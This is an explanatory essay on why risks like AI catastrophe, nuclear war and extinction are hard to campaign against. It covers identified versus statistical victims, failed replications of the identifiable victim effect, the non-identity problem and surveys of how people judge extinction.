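# Campaigning against risks that have no past victims: public urgency, future people and advanced AI

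## What it means for a risk to have no past victims

Some campaigns ask governments to act against a disaster that has never happened. Campaigners have warned of a full nuclear war, asteroid impacts and the worst that climate change could bring. In recent years a growing number have warned of catastrophic AI risk, the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Unlike most other campaigners, they cannot introduce ministers to people the disaster has already affected, as a road safety campaigner can by bringing a bereaved parent to a meeting.

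Campaigners against such risks make preventive claims, meaning claims that people need to act now to stop a harm that has not yet occurred. Preventive claims are common. An engineer who asks for a crash barrier on a sharp bend makes one, and can usually cite earlier crashes there, but there can be no earlier case of human extinction. In *Existential Advocacy* (2024), a study of lawyers and other legal advocates who work on extinction risks, Bliss argues that nobody can work out the safeguards by trial and error, because even one failure would be too many. He takes the point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk" for threats of extinction or of some other irreversible destruction of human potential. Bliss interviewed 53 people and acknowledges that he became an active participant in the discussions he was studying, so his account is sympathetic.

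### Identified and statistical victims

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling described a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. Small donations flood the post office. He then imagined a news report that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will decline and slightly more people will die of preventable causes. Hardly anyone reacts. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with this passage, which is still the usual introduction to the subject.

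The girl is an identified victim, meaning a particular person, known or already determined, who has suffered harm or is about to. The Massachusetts patients are statistical victims, because a certain number of people are expected to suffer harm but no one knows who they will be.

People can be identified victims before they have suffered any harm. Miners trapped underground are identified victims while they are still alive, whereas the miners who will be trapped by next year's collapse are statistical victims. Victims can also be identified without a name or a face. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, used a minimal form of identification. Participants in their laboratory could compensate other people who lost money, and these losers had either been determined already or were about to be, but participants learned nothing personal about them in either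 case. Cryder and Loewenstein, in *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity*, accordingly describe an unidentified victim as one "not yet determined". Somebody like Adam Raine is at the other extreme of identification. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) discuss his death in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, alongside news stories that linked suicides to AI.

Statistical victims are known only through arithmetic. Suppose a safer junction lowers the yearly risk of death by one in 10,000 for each of 100,000 drivers. The expected saving is ten lives a year, but the drivers saved never find out who they are. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL), Part III* (Banzhaf, 2020) uses a highway improvement to show how naturally analysts describe a policy's effect as a number of lives saved, perhaps with a margin of error.

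Jenni and Loewenstein also point out that people generally decide about identified victims after some event has put them in danger, and about statistical victims before it. They suggest that the difference between the two kinds of victim may be one of degree. If 120 people are likely to die in a plane crash this year, they are 120 among the millions who fly, but once a plane has crashed and killed everyone aboard, they are 120 out of 120. If the share of a group at risk is what matters to people, the two kinds of victim belong on a single scale, which runs from a slight risk spread over a whole population to certain death for every member of a group.

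An extreme risk can have no past victims even when its expected death toll matches that of a familiar risk. In a simple example, two villages each have 100 people and replace anyone they lose. In the village on the main road, every inhabitant has an independent 1% chance of dying in traffic each year. The village below the dam has safe streets, but each year there is a 1% chance that the dam bursts and drowns everybody. In any year that begins with both villages intact, the expected number of deaths in each is one. Over ten years, the village on the main road will lose about ten people, and anyone who wants a speed limit can name them. The village below the dam has roughly a 90% chance of having no deaths over the same period, but if the dam does burst, no villager will be left to ask for a stronger one.

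### Present and future people

Another distinction is between present and future people. Present people are those alive now, including any who would be harmed much later in their lives, as a child born in 2026 could be by something that happens in 2090. Future people are not yet born, and their existence and identity may depend on what others do now.

Campaigns on extreme risks can appeal to concern for people who already exist or for future generations, and the advocates whom Bliss studied did both. They argued that an existential catastrophe would kill or ruin the lives of a great many existing people and also prevent the generations that might have followed. Several thought the second group could be vastly larger, but they also found it hard to feel anything for them. One said of people who do not exist yet that "you can't have a graphic documentary about them".

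These risks can affect future people in two ways, which campaigners do not always distinguish. A much hotter climate would harm people born in 2080, whereas human extinction in 2060 would prevent anyone from being born then. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction wrongs or harms the people who would otherwise have existed. The date of the feared event therefore matters a good deal to campaigners. If catastrophe from AI could arrive within a few decades, most people now alive would be among its victims, and a campaign could make its whole case without mentioning the unborn.

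### Three meanings of "no victims"

When people say that a risk has no victims, they may mean that it has harmed nobody yet, that nobody can say whom it will harm, or that the people it would harm do not yet exist. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, as the following five risks show.

| Risk | Has it harmed anyone yet? | Can anyone say whom it will harm? | Are those people alive now? |
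|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths | Yes, every day | No, only roughly how many | Next year's victims, nearly all |
| Nuclear war | Yes, in 1945, but never in a war between nuclear-armed states | Partly: people near likely targets | Yes, if it comes soon; later, others too |
| Large asteroid impact | No human being | Not until astronomers find the object and work out its path | Depends on the date |
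| Climate change | Yes | By region and age more than by name | Some are, many are not |
| Loss of control over AI | Not on the scale campaigners fear | In the worst case, everyone alive at the time | Yes, if it comes soon; extinction would also prevent later births |

Road crashes have many past victims, but nobody knows who the next ones will be. Because so many people have already died, safety officials can forecast next year's toll with some confidence, and grieving families can speak for future victims.

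Climate change has harmed people too, but the harm is harder to trace to particular victims. A heatwave kills particular people, and some of them would have died in a cooler summer anyway. Researchers can estimate how many deaths warming added but can't identify which ones, so victims can be statistical even when the harm is entirely in the past.

A large asteroid impact has no human victims because the last one on a truly global scale happened before humans existed. Scientists still have evidence about the risk. Bliss reports that they have studied the sky and the geological record and concluded that such impacts are infrequent, so the near-term danger is slight. The lack of past victims is therefore a separate problem from the lack of evidence, though the two are easy to confuse.

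The evidence is much thinner for AI. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord published his best guesses for the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century: one in 1,000 from nuclear war, the same from climate change, one in ten from AI, and one in six from all causes. William MacAskill, another philosopher close to the same movement, has suggested a total that is probably below 1%. Bliss, who reports both estimates, adds the usual caveat that such figures are highly speculative and could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Forecasts of next year's road deaths don't differ that widely. The possible victims of an AI catastrophe are still statistical victims in the strict sense, since one can multiply a probability by a population, but that probability rests on judgement rather than a count of earlier cases.

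Whether a risk has past victims also depends on how widely one defines it. Nuclear war has none if it means two states fighting each other with nuclear weapons, which has never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues take a wider view. They argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, could move its audience because people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and because many still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The same problem of definition arises with AI. People have attributed deaths to chatbots, and those deaths count as harm from AI. It is much less clear that they count as harm from the risk that extinction campaigners have in mind, because a chatbot can contribute to a death without anybody losing control of an advanced system. People can therefore choose a definition that suits what they want to say about whether AI already has victims.

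### The argument under test

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important, as distinct from what they think about it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But in their own June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland), respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A person may be worried about AI and never raise it with a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues think this matters because elites and institutions largely settle policy on issues of low salience. They are arguing for a particular campaign strategy, so their reading of the polls is not neutral, but the distinction between salience and opinion holds whether or not their strategy is right.

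The pessimistic case against campaigns on extreme risks then runs as follows.

1. Policy attention rises mainly when identified people have come to harm or when the public and officials have seen an accident.
2. The feared catastrophe has supplied neither, and may supply them only when it is too late.
3. Stories, stand-in victims (living or fictional people whose stories represent those who would come to harm later) and moral appeals do not create comparable urgency.

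Conclusion: campaigns against such risks will win too little, too late.

The first premise has academic support. In their edited volume *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) connect the pull of identified victims with a public habit of spending on treatment ahead of prevention. Psychologists have also run experiments that compare what people give, or say they would give, to identified and statistical victims. Those experiments concern individuals, who may behave differently from a legislature that has a budget and faces lobbying. Evidence about policy has to come from what governments did after accidents, how often they did nothing, and what rules they adopted before anyone had died. Because the premise includes the word "mainly", it would take many rules of this last kind to refute it.

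For extinction, the second premise is partly true by definition, since nobody would be left to legislate afterwards. For lesser disasters, it is an empirical question. A disaster might kill millions and leave governments standing, and Bliss notes that smaller catastrophes may be more likely than extinction in the near term. Useful evidence therefore includes records of accidents, lesser harms and near misses in which luck or safeguards prevented disaster. For AI, it also includes anything that helps to settle whether serious failures would begin small and visible, or whether the first one people noticed would already be irreparable. The choice of category matters here too, because a wide enough category will nearly always include a past victim.

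Testing the third premise requires comparisons. Researchers can show different messages to randomly chosen groups of voters or legislators, poll people before and after a film, or trace what rival campaigns won. Trippenbach and colleagues accept something close to this premise for messages about extinction, though they think stories of harms people already recognise can move the public. The word "comparable" matters in the premise because a message about extinction may well move people more than no message would, but still much less than the news of one death.

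## Do identified victims move people more than statistics?

Schelling's story of the six-year-old girl comes from his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He wrote that the death of a particular person stirs "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", and that most of this disappears when the death is statistical. Researchers now call this difference the identified (or identifiable) victim effect. People do more for an identified person in need than for an unidentified one.

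The news has many examples of identified victims attracting large donations. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) mentions Baby Jessica, a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and received over $700,000 from the public, and a dog stranded on a ship in the Pacific, whose rescue attracted more than $48,000. But people remember these cases because they are unusual. Most sick children are just as identifiable as Baby Jessica and never receive money from strangers, so anecdotes can't show how large the effect is on average or what causes it.

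### Four explanations

Jenni and Loewenstein picked out four differences between the girl and the Massachusetts patients that might explain the effect. The obvious one is vividness, since a newspaper can print her photograph and interview her parents. Another is certainty, because she will die without the operation, whereas each hospital patient faces only a slightly higher risk. People may see her death as a loss to avert and a lower death rate as a gain, and they tend to dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size.

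Timing may matter too, because once misfortune has struck, people can ask who is to blame and who ought to help. Beforehand, nobody can take responsibility for every tragedy that might happen. The remaining explanation is that people respond to the share of a group that is at risk, as with the passengers of the crashed plane. The girl is a group of one, so the operation would save the whole group.

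In two studies, Jenni and Loewenstein found strong support for the idea that people respond to the share of a group at risk, and only weak support for the other explanations. This could help campaigners against catastrophe. A disaster that has never happened is at a disadvantage in vividness, certainty and timing, but not necessarily in the share of people at risk. A burst dam can kill a whole village, and extinction would kill everyone. If people judged risks by share alone, they would worry more about the dam than about scattered traffic deaths with the same expected toll. The best-known later experiments focused on the identified person and did not test this prediction.

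### The experiments behind the effect

Small and Loewenstein doubted that proportions fully explained why identified victims move people more than statistics. They also noted that donors who give more after seeing a child's photograph may be responding to something about that child rather than to the fact that the victim is a particular child. Their experiments therefore left out any details about the victims.

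In a laboratory experiment, each student received $10 in tokens, and half then lost the money in a card draw. Students who had kept their money could share it with one who had lost theirs. Some drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards. Those who drew first gave more, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the gifts varied from person to person). The experimenters assigned students to the two versions in groups of ten rather than one by one, so the evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of students.

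Small and Loewenstein then approached people in public places around Pittsburgh, paid them $5 for an unrelated survey and handed them an appeal from Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity. Some read that the charity had already chosen which of four needy families would get a house, and others read that it had not yet chosen. The difference in giving shrank to about a quarter of a standard deviation and was only just statistically significant.

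Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested whether the number of victims matters. Students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem read about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless the public raised money for a drug. The total needed was 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases. Some students learned nothing about the children, while others learned their ages, or their ages and names, or saw pictures as well. Providing all these details raised the amount students said they would give to a single child, but made no significant difference to what they offered the group. In a second experiment with 112 students, they felt more distress about a single identified child (5.3 on a seven-point scale) than about a single child without details (about 4.0), and those who felt more distress tended to offer more.

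The third experiment used real money, as did a companion paper, Kogut and Ritov's *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), in which over 90% of the students who saw one identified child gave something. Kogut and Ritov acknowledge that their victims were attractive young children from the students' own society, and that other victims might not produce the effect.

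Small and colleagues invited people on a Pennsylvania campus to give part of a $5 survey payment to Save the Children. One appeal was about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and showed her picture. The other gave figures about hunger affecting millions of people in several African countries. The table compares the results of these experiments.

| Experiment | People | Average for the identified victim | Average for the comparison | Real money? |
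|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein, laboratory | 76 | $3.42 of $10 (loser already drawn) | $2.12 (loser not yet drawn) | Yes |
| Small and Loewenstein, Pittsburgh | 234 | $2.93 of $5 (family already chosen) | $2.33 (family not yet chosen) | Yes |
| Kogut and Ritov, first experiment | 247, in eight conditions | 83.9 shekels (one child with age, name and picture) | 47.2 shekels (one child without details) | No |
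| Kogut and Ritov, third experiment | 78 | 6.4 shekels (one identified child) | 3.2 shekels (eight identified children) | Yes |
| Kogut and Ritov, companion paper | 153, in four conditions | 10.7 shekels (one identified child) | 5.0 shekels (eight identified children) | Yes |
| Small and colleagues, first study | 121, in four conditions | $2.83 of $5 (Rokia) | $1.17 (hunger statistics) | Yes |

Small and colleagues also tested whether thinking harder would make people more consistent. Before the appeal, half of the participants in the first study read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson made giving more consistent by reducing gifts to Rokia, which averaged $1.36 among people who read it and $2.83 among those who didn't. Gifts in response to the statistics hardly differed, averaging $1.26 with the lesson and $1.17 without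 it.

In another study, Small and colleagues put the hunger figures next to Rokia's story, and gifts to her dropped from $2.38 to $1.43. In a further study, participants first either solved arithmetic problems or described their feelings about words such as "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia less, while gifts for statistical victims did not change significantly. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberation weakens sympathy for an identified victim but cannot create it for a statistic. If they are right, campaigners on any risk without past victims could not argue the public into caring.

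The evidence has weaknesses. The appeal promised that a gift would change Rokia's life, whereas people who read about millions of hungry strangers might reasonably have wondered what $5 could do. Small and colleagues admit that this might explain part of the gap, but doubt that it explains why the lesson or the arithmetic reduced gifts to Rokia. A more awkward problem is that sympathy was supposed to be the cause, yet participants in the first study did not report significantly stronger feelings about Rokia than about the statistics.

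### Scope neglect and compassion fade

Extreme risks involve very large numbers, so it matters whether people's concern grows in line with the size of a problem. When it doesn't, this is called scope neglect. The standard example is a survey about migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. The amount people would pay for nets varied only slightly as the number of affected birds rose from 2,000 to 200,000. Kogut and Ritov, who describe the survey, also cite a study in which people would not pay significantly more to save ten times as many human lives.

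Compassion fade is the stronger claim that concern falls as the number of victims rises. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), an essay on genocide, Paul Slovic uses "psychic numbing" for a related pattern in which people who would make great efforts to rescue one person become indifferent to somebody who is "one of many" in a larger problem. Raising an estimated death toll from a million to a billion would gain a campaigner little under scope neglect and could reduce concern under compassion fade.

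One explanation is that people's feelings depend on whether there is a victim, and they take the number of victims into account only when they calculate. If so, people should pay more attention to numbers when they have to compare causes, as they did in Kogut and Ritov's study. Students who saw only one appeal gave more to the single child than to the eight, but students who had to choose between the two preferred the group. Adding statistics reduced giving in Small and colleagues' joint appeal, but their donors were deciding only how much to give to Rokia and could not help a larger group instead. A legislature dividing up a budget is more like the students who had to choose, at least when someone presents the rival claims together.

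Other researchers have found the effects in some people and not in others. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, report that people with collectivist values were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to eight. In Sabato and Kogut's *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* (2021), donors gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones when the experimenters had put them in a bad mood, but not when they had been put in a good one. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports compassion fade among non-environmentalists but not among environmentalists. These could all be real limits on a real effect, but small experiments on an effect that doesn't exist would also tend to produce positive results in some subgroups and not in others.

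### The failed replications

*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier evidence that identifying a victim has little effect on helping. In 2016, Lee and Feeley published a meta-analysis that statistically combined 41 effects from 22 experiments. The average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05. On that estimate, identification accounts for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in how much people help. Correlations in the biggest studies were close to zero, including one of 0.004 in a study with 12,802 participants.

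Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies to allow for publication bias, the tendency of researchers to submit, and journals to print, mainly positive results. They found moderate evidence of this bias, and correcting for it reduced the average correlation to 0.002. The data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

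Maier and colleagues also ran a conceptual replication of Small and colleagues' experiments, testing the same idea without copying every detail. They found no identified victim effect. They estimated that it explained 0% of the variation, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was only 0.3%.

Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment much more closely, using the same pictures (slightly distorted) and replacing the Israeli names with American ones. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions, compared with 112 students in the original. The combined effect of being single and being identified explained about 6% of the variation in what the students offered, but none in the replication. Participants in the replication offered no more money for a single child with a name and a picture than for one without them.

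Both failed replications are far larger than the originals, and the second was preregistered, which left less room for choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. But Gilad Feldman is an author of both, and FORRT, which maintains an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate either *Sympathy and callousness* or Kogut and Ritov's study. Students in Kogut and Ritov's study could name any sum, whereas Majumder and colleagues asked people to imagine giving away up to $5. The average answer was around $3, and in one condition about 36% of participants chose the maximum, so the scale may have hidden some differences.

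Hypothetical gifts are a poor guide to actual giving. O'Connor, Lee and colleagues (2022) cite studies in several areas, including donations, in which people's answers about imaginary situations failed to predict what they did in realistic ones. This weakens both the replication by Majumder and colleagues and the hypothetical experiments that made the effect famous.

### What survives

Adding a name and a photograph to a charity appeal probably increases donations very little on average, though it may still affect how people feel. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child repeatedly strengthened people's emotions without making them more willing to donate. In one study, a letter from parents to their child who had died of cancer stirred more emotion than a description of a hospital's work, but left people less willing to give.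 A campaigner who has seen an audience cry at a bereaved parent's testimony could easily overestimate its effect.

Replications have supported scope neglect more than compassion fade. In Majumder and colleagues' study, participants offered about as much to eight children as to one. There was no sign that the larger group put them off, but it did not make them more generous either. Participants also offered about a quarter of a standard deviation less to children described as Russian than to children described as American. Whether a victim seems to be "one of us" may therefore matter more than whether the victim is identified.

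The minimal effect that Small and Loewenstein found is harder to judge. Even the unidentified child in Kogut and Ritov's story was a particular child, already ill in a hospital. Adding a picture therefore does not test whether people respond differently to a victim who exists and one who has yet to be picked by chance. That difference is what matters for preventive claims, and the direct evidence for it is two modest experiments over twenty years old.

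A tiny average effect is also compatible with a few enormous ones, such as the $700,000 that Baby Jessica received. Outside the laboratory, an identified victim may matter mainly because reporters and donors notice the case at all, whereas an experimenter guarantees some attention by handing every participant an appeal. Most victims would still get nothing, and a campaign could not count on finding the exception, but a single exception might change a law. Donation experiments are badly suited to detecting such rare effects. They take a few dollars from people thinking alone for a few minutes, while political action involves organised groups and officials who have to defend their decisions.

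*The elusive power of the individual victim* comes closest to a political test, because it measured support for policies and willingness to volunteer as well as donations. Appeals about one victim did no better than appeals about many. Psychology therefore supports the pessimistic case against campaigns on extreme risks much less than Schelling's story suggests, and that case's claim about policy attention has to rest mainly on what governments do after disasters.

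### Is it a mistake to favour the identified person?

Even if most people do not favour identified victims, some do, and governments have to decide whether to do so. Suppose a health service can afford only one of two measures. It can treat Anna, who will otherwise certainly die, or protect a million people who each face a one-in-a-million risk of death. Each measure saves one life in expectation. If the million risks are independent, then without protection there is about a 37% chance that nobody in the group dies, a 37% chance that one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do.

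When the numbers are equal, people may choose Anna only to break the tie. So suppose the risk is two in a million. Protecting the group now saves two lives in expectation, while treating Anna saves one. A utilitarian, who counts every life equally, would call treating Anna a mistake. Small and colleagues are more cautious. They say no one knows the correct amount to spend on a life, so the fault is inconsistency rather than excessive generosity to people like Anna. They add that a poster child may raise money that nobody would otherwise have given, but that does little for a health service with a fixed budget.

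A stronger defence of choosing Anna draws on contractualism, a view associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that people must be able to justify their actions to each person affected. In one version, each person's complaint is considered separately, and complaints cannot be added together. Anna can object that she will die. Each person in the group can object only that they will go on living with a two-in-a-million risk, and people accept larger risks than that for convenience. Anna's complaint therefore outweighs theirs, even if there are a million of them. On this view, people who favour Anna are responding to how much one person stands to lose, rather than to her name and face.

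The reply is that the complaints in the group look small only because nobody knows who will die. Imagine that the million people live alone and own the same model of boiler, and that two of the boilers have a fault that will kill the owner. Those two owners stand to lose as much as Anna does. If the health service chooses Anna, it lets two people die to save one because no inspector has found the faulty boilers yet, which seems a bad reason. The reply is weaker when chance has not yet settled who will die, as with a road accident next year, because no particular person yet has a large complaint that the health service is overlooking.

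The contractualist defence can also support campaigns against catastrophe, because it depends on the size of each person's risk and not on whether anyone can name the victims. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten. If that were the chance of everyone's death, a narrower outcome than the one he estimates, each person alive at the time would have a complaint 50,000 times as large as a boiler owner's. If the true chance is one in a million, the complaint almost vanishes. In this form the argument covers only people who will exist whatever the government decides, so it does not settle what anyone owes to people whose existence depends on the decision.

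## Concern for people who do not yet exist

The people who will die on the roads next year are statistical victims today, but by the end of that year we will know their names, and their families will be able to say that a safer junction would have saved them. A campaigner who speaks for people born in 2300 can't count on a similar complaint, because the policy under debate may affect which people are born, and those it harms might never have existed without it.

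Future people are also easy to ignore. They cannot vote, return a favour or take revenge, and *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* describes distant generations as the "ultimate outgroup" because they are complete strangers. Official calculations can also give them less weight, because economists who compare costs and benefits usually apply a discount rate, which makes later effects count for less. At 3% a year, a death a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a death today, and 10,000 deaths in 500 years' time count for less than a hundredth of one death today. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) argued that this is unjustified. Money can earn interest over time, which is a reason to discount money, but it is hard to see why that would make a later death less bad.

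### The non-identity problem

Parfit also raised a problem that would remain even if economists stopped discounting. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), he considers a wealthy society choosing between a risky energy policy and a safe one. The risky policy makes its members slightly better off, but toxic waste will probably leak 500 years later and kill tens of thousands of people. He then supposes that the society chooses the risky policy and the leak happens.

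1. The choice of policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children.
2. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm. If a couple conceives at a different moment, they will almost certainly have a different child.
3. These differences spread through later generations, so after 500 years the two policies lead to entirely different populations.
4. The people who die in the leak would therefore never have existed under the safe policy.
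5. If their lives were worth living until then, the risky policy was not worse for them than never existing.
6. If an act can be wrong only when it is worse for somebody, the society did nothing wrong to them.

Parfit once asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars, a question that makes step 3 seem less extravagant. He thought the argument's conclusion was clearly false. The non-identity problem is his name for the difficulty of explaining why it is false.

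The problem affects only some of the people who are unborn when somebody acts. The teaching notes *Derek Parfit, Energy Policy and the Further Future* describe a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, which causes a catastrophe two centuries later. The same people are born whether or not he checks the tank, so his laziness makes them worse off and they are victims in the ordinary sense. A campaigner for tank inspections can point to these victims, but a campaigner against the energy policy that produced the waste may have none to point to, even though the leak kills just as many people.

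### Can a campaigner still point to a victim?

Some philosophers accept the conclusion. David Boonin, whom Parfit discusses, agrees that the risky policy makes the future much worse but denies that choosing it is wrong. He compares such choices to keeping a small sum that an aid agency could have used to save a distant child. On his view, a campaigner can argue only that one future would be better than another, because there is no victim or wrongdoer to point to. Boonin concedes that his view is hard to believe when the policy kills tens of thousands of people.

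David Heyd accepts similar conclusions, but one of his examples is more useful to campaigners. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his case of somebody who buries glass in a wood before conceiving a child. Burying the glass may not make that child worse off, if the child would not otherwise have existed, but a neighbour's child can step on the glass too. Campaigners can likewise look for people whom the same policy harms and who would have existed without it.

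Parfit himself rejects step 6. He thought it makes no moral difference that nobody in particular is worse off, a position he called the No Difference View. If the same number of people will live under either policy, it is worse if those who live have worse lives. A campaigner can then condemn the risky policy without claiming that it has victims. This view is difficult to extend to choices that change how many people live. If we simply add up everybody's wellbeing, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can count as better than a smaller, flourishing one, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Others hold a Two-Tier View, on which the risky policy is objectionable, but less so than if it had made particular people worse off.

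Other philosophers change the definition of harm so that the policy still has victims. Seana Shiffrin imagines a gold bar that falls from the sky as a gift and hits you on the head. It harms you, even though the gold more than compensates you. In the same way, the leak could harm the people it kills even though they owe their existence to the policy. Others argue that the leak violates these people's rights. Campaigners want a victim to point to, and either argument would give them one.

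Parfit objected with two cases. Any child Sarah has will have a life well worth living but will die at forty of an inherited disease. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think Clare ought to wait and Sarah does nothing wrong by having a child. Yet if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so harm to the child can't explain what Clare does wrong. People who regard the leak as a killing may find the comparison strained, since neither woman kills anybody.

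Some philosophers have also tried to find a harm in the ordinary sense. Melinda Roberts proposed one for Parfit's similar case of a society that uses up its natural resources. Greene (2016) replied in *Roberts on Depletion* that this harm is many orders of magnitude too small to explain why the policy seems wrong.

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that people have a moral reason not to create lives insofar as those lives contain suffering. A campaigner could therefore cite the pain of the people who die in the leak. But Pummer also holds that nobody is required to create happy lives for the sake of the happiness in them. His view therefore gives future people no comparable weight in the case against extinction, which would prevent their lives.

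Campaigners tend to say that "the people of the twenty-sixth century" will be worse off. This is true if the phrase means whoever is alive then, just as "Clare's child" can mean whichever child she has. Parfit thought that no familiar moral principle leads from such a claim to the conclusion that somebody has acted wrongly, but he was uneasy about raising the problem in policy debates. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes him as saying in 1983 that he was "tempted to suppress the argument", in case people concluded that they need not care as much about the distant effects of their policies.

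*Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* (Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 763 people about ways to prevent the disabilities that the Zika virus can cause in babies. Mosquito control protects particular babies, whereas contraception lets women delay pregnancy and have different ones, so it makes no particular baby healthier. Most respondents preferred mosquito control, but 66% of that group said non-identity had not influenced them, as did 95% of those who preferred contraception. In one thought experiment, most judged it wrong and harmful to lower future people's quality of life, even though no particular person would be worse off. The respondents had volunteered through an online magazine and half had a graduate degree, so they were not typical of the public. But the researchers had explained the problem to them before the thought experiments.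 If it had little influence on them even then, it probably isn't what stops the wider public from caring about future people. It matters more to lawyers and officials, who may have to say whose interests a policy damages.

### How bad people think extinction would be

The non-identity problem concerns which people will exist, while extinction raises the question of whether it matters that anyone exists at all. Parfit imagined everyone choosing to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children, so that human history ends when they die. Nobody dies early, but Parfit thought the loss of later generations would make this very much worse than a future with people in it.

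Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked the public about a similar puzzle, also adapted from Parfit. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most people rank them in that order, and the puzzle is which gap is larger. If only deaths count, the step from 0% to 80% is larger, because with today's population it means about 6.4 billion deaths, against 1.6 billion more for the step from 80% to 100%. The second step may be far larger if the long-term future is what counts, since the survivors of the lesser catastrophe could rebuild. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

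The question also varied between participants. Some read about zebras rather than humans, or about a catastrophe that left people sterile instead of killing them. Others read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, or a description of an extremely good and very long future that humanity would enjoy if it survived. The table shows how many participants found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

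| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Extremely good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

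Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect what would have come later. The zebra results fit this, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras. The sterility version made a clear difference in Britain, but the American difference was not statistically significant. The reminder's effect is harder to interpret because it told participants what to think about, and some may have followed its suggestion. Even after reading it, about half of the British participants and most of the Americans thought that the step to 80% was larger. The description of an extremely good future had the biggest effect, but no campaigner can guarantee such a future.

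People devoted to reducing existential risk answered the plain question very differently from everyone else. A campaigner from that group could easily assume that "extinction" makes an audience think of the loss of the whole future, when most of them think of a very large number of deaths.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how extinction compares with other problems. In one US survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another US sample ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Car crashes came last, although they have more past victims than almost anything else on the list, so a long record of deaths evidently does not guarantee that people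 will rank an issue highly.

People ranked extinction low even though the median estimate of its chance this century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese respondents. When researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority, the median answers were 30% and 40%, respectively. Coleman and colleagues then tried to raise its priority. In one experiment, participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people, which lowered the probability they required for extinction to be the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. In another, they received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying an event's probability by the size of its consequences. Neither changed the priority people gave to extinction. The training did lower their estimates of its probability, which is the opposite of what a campaigner would want. The surveys took place between July 2022 and March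 2024, so opinion may have shifted since.

### Leaving something for later players

People may care about later generations and still fail to protect them. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) designed a game in which five players share a pool of 100 units and each can take up to 20. If the group takes no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next five players; otherwise, all later groups get nothing. After each group, there is an 80% chance that another will follow.

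When players decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of ten units. Yet of the 18 pools that continued to a second group, only four refilled in time for it, and none lasted until the fourth group. If each of five players independently has a 68% chance of showing restraint, all five will do so only about 15% of the time.

Hauser and colleagues then had players vote on how much to take, and everyone had to take the median amount. The pool now survived if at least three of the five players voted for restraint, which would happen about 81% of the time at the earlier rate of restraint. But restraint rose to 88%, probably because players no longer feared that others would waste their sacrifice, and all 20 pools survived. Far fewer pools survived when two of the five players could ignore the vote. In simulations based on the players' decisions, only 1.5% of those pools survived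 15 groups, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five players.

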